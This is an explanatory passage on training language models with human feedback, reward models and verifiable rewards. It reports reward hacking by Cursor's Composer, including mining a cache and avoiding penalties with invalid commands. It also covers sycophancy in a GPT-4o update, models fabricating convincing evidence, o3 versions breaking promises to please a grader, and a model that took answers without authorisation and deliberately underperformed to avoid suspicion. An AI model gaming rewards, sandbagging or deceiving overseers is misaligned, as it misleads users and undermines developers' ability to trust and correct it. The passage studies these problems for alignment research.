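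Even if a learner can estimate the teacher's mood, its designer must decide how it should use that estimate. Early and colleagues ask whether a learner should maximise ratings with a person's biases included or removed, and leave the question open. The answer depends on the task. An assistant that chooses dinner should take its owner's mood into account, because the right meal depends on it. But if a tired teacher overlooks spilled water, the designer wants the rating the teacher would have given when rested. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) similarly separates what a person wants, which it assumes is fixed, from their visible reactions, which change. When tiredness changes the ratings but not what the teacher wants, the program should estimate its effect and remove it before training. If the designer instead adds tiredness to the robot's state,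 the ratings may become Markovian and learning may converge, but the robot could learn to work carelessly when the teacher is tired.

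## Human approval and automatic checks in training language models

The choice between human judgement and a coded reward arises on its largest scale in training language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of existing text, so at this stage it continues a text instead of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was the American president in 2006, the model correctly added George W. Bush, then drifted to an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

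A program can easily check whether an answer contains a particular name. Checking whether the answer is clear and useful is much harder, and people often can't explain why they prefer one answer to another. Simple formulas have failed to measure these qualities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 model trained to write summaries that score well on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The model's summaries scored well but were barely readable.

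### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model without a hand-designed reward function, in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

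The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out, the usual formula for turning scores into choices is the one from the backflip study, applied to whole answers. If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, fitting reduces the loss

$$L = -\ln P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \ln\left(1+e^{-[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]}\right)$$

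Suppose the reward model scores a clear answer 3 and a rambling one 1. It predicts that a person will choose the clear answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses the clear answer and 2.13 if the person chooses the rambling one. In the second case, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is about seven times as large, so fitting changes the scores more.

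The last step maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's, and β controls how heavily the objective penalizes this change. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

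The penalty matters most when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer 1% of the time and a plain one otherwise, and the reward model mistakenly scores the flattering answer 2 points higher.

| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

A large β limits the harm from such mistakes, but it limits what the model learns from correct scores just as much.

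In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, people preferred the RLHF model 85% of the time. These figures measure human approval, which RLHF trains models to increase, so they are weaker evidence that the answers were correct.

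### What freezing the reward model fixes

A person who rates answers live may tire or raise their standards. A reward model with fixed parameters assigns the same score to a given prompt and answer throughout a training run, so the reward is stationary. The reward is also Markovian if the state includes the conversation so far. This removes one obstacle to convergence, although the Q-learning theorem still doesn't cover large neural networks.

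RLHF can also avoid the loops that praise creates. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each episode ended after the model wrote one reply to a fixed conversation and received a score, so the model could not collect the same praise twice. The drawback, common to myopic learners, is that the training doesn't show when a reply that pleases the user now may harm them later.

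A frozen reward model also preserves the raters' errors. Wen and colleagues distinguish what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what people approve when they have limited time, and from what the reward model predicts they will approve. If raters overlook mistakes in confident prose, the reward model learns to score confident mistakes highly. It then repeats this error every time, so the error is easier to exploit than a rater's occasional slip.

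A frozen reward model also goes out of date as the language model and its users change. One of Meta's reward models, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in that month's data, but only 56 to 58% in the next three batches. On later batches in which annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy was 50 to 51%, about chance. A reward model that also learned from the newer batches reached about 74% on the September data and the next three batches. Meta therefore kept adding new comparisons, which lets the reward change between rounds of training.

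Version 12 of Meta's model shows that a high score can be misleading. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, the highest figure for any version. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When version 12 was tested with real users, the people who used it engaged 2.9% less. It also used emojis much more often. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

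Seven of the eight versions Meta released publicly raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. But engagement is another kind of approval, because it measures how much people use the characters, not whether the conversations are good for them. Other abilities also got worse. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

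### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had combined several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

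A little arithmetic shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Say the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the users' ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the flattering answer's lead is

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

The honest answer wins as long as the ratings have less than a third of the weight. Beyond that point, training favours flattery.

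OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The company had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other behavioural tests generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in that trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

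In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading advice to quit a job, long before learning whether the advice was good. The evidence that such ratings contributed to the sycophancy is only moderately strong, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

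### Mistakes that become harder to spot

Training on approval may also make wrong answers more convincing, which would be a more serious problem than flattery because flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people, with the story in front of them, had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

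| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | People's judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

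The share of correct answers barely rose. After training, the model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, for its wrong answers and argued more consistently. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so the students relied on their own tests, which many of these programs passed.

These are large effects, but the set-up probably exaggerated them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore do little better than guess, and could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

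Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer language model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They did not repeat the tests with people, the other reward model or the programs.

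The programming result has a different limitation, which is that the reward came from automatic tests rather than a person's judgement. The researchers gave a point to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate how the students checked programs. The study is good evidence that optimising against a weak check can fool people who rely on similar checks, but it does not show how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

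### Answers that a program can check

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true standard, such as passing every test for a program. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Since 2025, developers have relied heavily on this kind of training, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or runs tests on the model's code.

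Automatic checks are coded rewards, like the self-driving car's, but they avoid much of the work that made that reward difficult to design. Designers don't have to decide how much worse a crash is than a late arrival, and one short program that compares answers can serve thousands of mathematics problems. They do have to find problems with known answers and write good tests. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and verifiable rewards as a way to raise performance where answers can be checked.

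A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which Nie and colleagues also used with their reward model. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the simplest form, an answer's estimated advantage is its reward minus that average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

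Developers therefore need harder problems as a model improves. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes how it produced them for its own model, Composer. An AI agent deleted a feature from a working program, and Composer had to write it again. The program's existing tests determined the reward. Composer improved during training until it could solve most of the problems, so Cursor kept choosing and creating harder ones, 25 times as many as for the previous version.

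Verifiable rewards have produced large gains. Nie and colleagues credit them with making reinforcement learning effective for tasks such as mathematics and programming, and note that models have reached gold-medal standard at the 2024 international programming olympiad and the 2025 international mathematics olympiad. Human raters could not have supplied this signal as cheaply, or reliably recognised correct solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

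Composer found exploits, as earlier systems had in games and robotics. In one task, the agent had deleted a function but left behind a cache, a file of stored results from an earlier check of the code. Composer worked out the file's format and recovered the function's specification from it. In another task, it translated compiled Java code into readable code to reconstruct a software interface. The rewritten features may have worked, but Composer had partly avoided the work its developers wanted it to practise. The developers found these cases with AI tools that monitored its behaviour.

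### Siding with the grader

A model may learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, or it may learn to work out what any grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart. A model that tries to satisfy the grader also behaves exactly like one that tries to satisfy the user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore made what the grader rewards differ from what the user wants.

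Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the two styles. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader rather than users. Giving users the opposite preference is important because a model that reads only about what the grader rewards might assume that users prefer the same style.

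The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports that later versions sided more strongly with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the differences changed comparatively little across versions.

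Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar result. In Knox and Stone's terms, the model had begun to pursue the learning objective at the expense of the task objective.

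These figures don't measure how often the released o3 breaks promises, since the saved versions had no safety training and the researchers had planted the beliefs. A single training run also can't prove that reinforcement learning caused the change. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. Results from two other models support their view. After training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one coding style. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

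Højmark and colleagues also collect examples from models trained by other companies. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". With Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, so reading what a model writes is not enough to catch this behaviour.

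### Written rubrics and AI graders

Many tasks are harder to check than arithmetic but less subjective than matters of taste. For these, developers can have another language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that particular prompt. A rubric for a question about a swollen ankle, for example, might give 3 points for telling the person to see a doctor if they can't put weight on it, 2 points for advising rest, and −4 points for recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

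People can inspect a rubric before training starts, just as they can inspect a coded reward. Unlike most code, a rubric can refer to meaning, because the grader can recognise advice to rest, for example, in any wording. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so an answer that mentions every item and then adds a harmful suggestion can still earn full marks. The grader may also misapply the criteria.

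AI graders can also choose between two answers without a rubric, as human raters do. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a weakness in this method. They planted faults in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large and a small language model then revised each answer, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. They repeated this with complaints from real conversations. The last column covers only the cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the revision without feedback did not.

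| Revising model and source of complaints | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | AI grader chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted faults | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Small model, planted faults | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Small model, real complaints | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but the grader often preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. A further test suggests why. A model judging the small model's revisions chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the same fault without help, but in 72.2% of cases where it needed the user's complaint. A grader is therefore less reliable on faults that a similar model can't find for itself, which are also the faults where a user's complaint is most valuable.

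The results for planted faults are more trustworthy than those for real complaints. Another AI grader, which saw the complaint, decided whether each revision had fixed the fault. Human checkers agreed with the grader well on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24).

### Learning from live users

Some companies now base the reward on how people react to a model while using it for work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Cursor's system, which turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the model, tests it for major faults and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparative test with users, the new model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

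Because the cycle is short, nearly all the feedback concerns the current model, which addresses the problem of the outdated reward model. Meta found a similar benefit when Nie and colleagues trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones. One measure of engagement rose by a further 10.6%.

Composer soon exploited gaps in the reward. Cursor had discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, a genuine attempt with probability $p$ of success earns $2p-1$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A discarded example earns 0, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask users unnecessary questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor then counted invalid commands as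 failures and changed the reward to stop the questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating when real users are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, which people have to run and maintain, but less convincing for conversation, since the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it. Even in programming, a model that politely explains a bad edit might get fewer dissatisfied replies.

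What one user wants may also be wrong for another. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a model that learned from the complaint might give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

A written complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the complaint without turning it into a score. After the user replies, the program gives the same model the original conversation and the reply, and calculates the model's new token probabilities. It then trains the model towards those probabilities, so that next time the model gives the better answer without the complaint. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also proposes that models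 learn from text they encounter in use, without annotators or simulated tasks.

Cursor uses a related method for mistakes within a long task, where it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of several hundred commands went wrong. It inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before a mistake and trains the model to act at that point as it would have with the hint. This solves part of the problem of matching feedback to the right action, which TAMER approached by dividing the credit for a key press among recent actions.

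Most of Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit. As coding agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.
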